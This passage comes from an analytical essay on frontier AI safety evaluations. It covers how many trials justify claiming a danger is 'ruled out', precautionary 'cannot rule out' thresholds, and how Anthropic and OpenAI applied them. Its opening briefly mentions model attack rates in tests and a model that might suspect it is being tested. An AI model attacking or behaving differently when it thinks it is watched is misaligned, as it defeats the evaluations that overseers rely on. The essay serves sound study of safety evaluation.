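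Whether such a result rules anything out depends on the number of tests. Passing even five would be strong evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol, since a model with Sol's 56% attack rate would have only a 1.6% chance of passing all five. But even if Astra had not suspected a test, the 95% upper limit on its attack rate would still be 45%.

Saying "we ruled out" a problem is a stronger claim than saying "we found no evidence of" it, because it implies that the search would have found the problem. A company can support the stronger claim by publishing the number of trials, the share of positive controls it caught and the upper limit that these imply. Anthropic moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one when it surveyed its employees about Opus 4.6. It found none who thought the model met the threshold, and concluded that the model was not at, "or very close to", full automation.

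### Is "cannot rule out" a good trigger?

When a company has neither a lower bound above a threshold nor an upper bound below it, the evidence doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, so the company needs a default. There is a good case for caution, because unnecessary safeguards waste money and annoy users, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic also argued that adopting the ASL-3 protections early gave it time to test and refine them before they were needed.

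Astra is the best example in favour of acting on a warning before there is proof. OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it announced that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker security. The case shows that such warnings can come early enough to be useful, though a single case can't show how often they are correct.

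The main objection to this kind of trigger is that it may reflect the limits of the tests more than the abilities of the model. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that behavioural tests can't establish an upper bound on ability, a company that applied it strictly could never clear a strong model at any threshold. Companies avoid this by adding words like "confidently", but then the rating depends on a judgement that outsiders can't see.

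People may also learn little about the danger from the announcement. If a company says "cannot rule out" for 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, someone who began with a 20% belief that a model was dangerous should raise it only to about 28%. If every new model gets the same rating, people can no longer use it to tell the models apart. A precautionary rating may also be hard to reverse, because removing the safeguards requires the upper bound that was missing in the first place. Keeping the safeguards has a downside, as OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

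These are good reasons for companies to publish more than a rating, but they do little to justify dropping the precaution. A company can apply strong safeguards and separately state what it has demonstrated and what it has not ruled out. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. It first announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and later announced that the model had reached it.

A harder problem is that companies don't always choose the same default. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an estimate just below a threshold would have triggered the stronger safeguards, because the company could not have shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. In August 2026, when its acceleration estimate was just below 2, Anthropic instead treated the threshold as not yet met. The two thresholds had different wording, and Anthropic may have had other reasons. But slowing research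 is probably a greater burden on a developer than adding classifiers to a product, and the more burdensome a precaution is, the more tempted a developer will be to demand proof of danger first.
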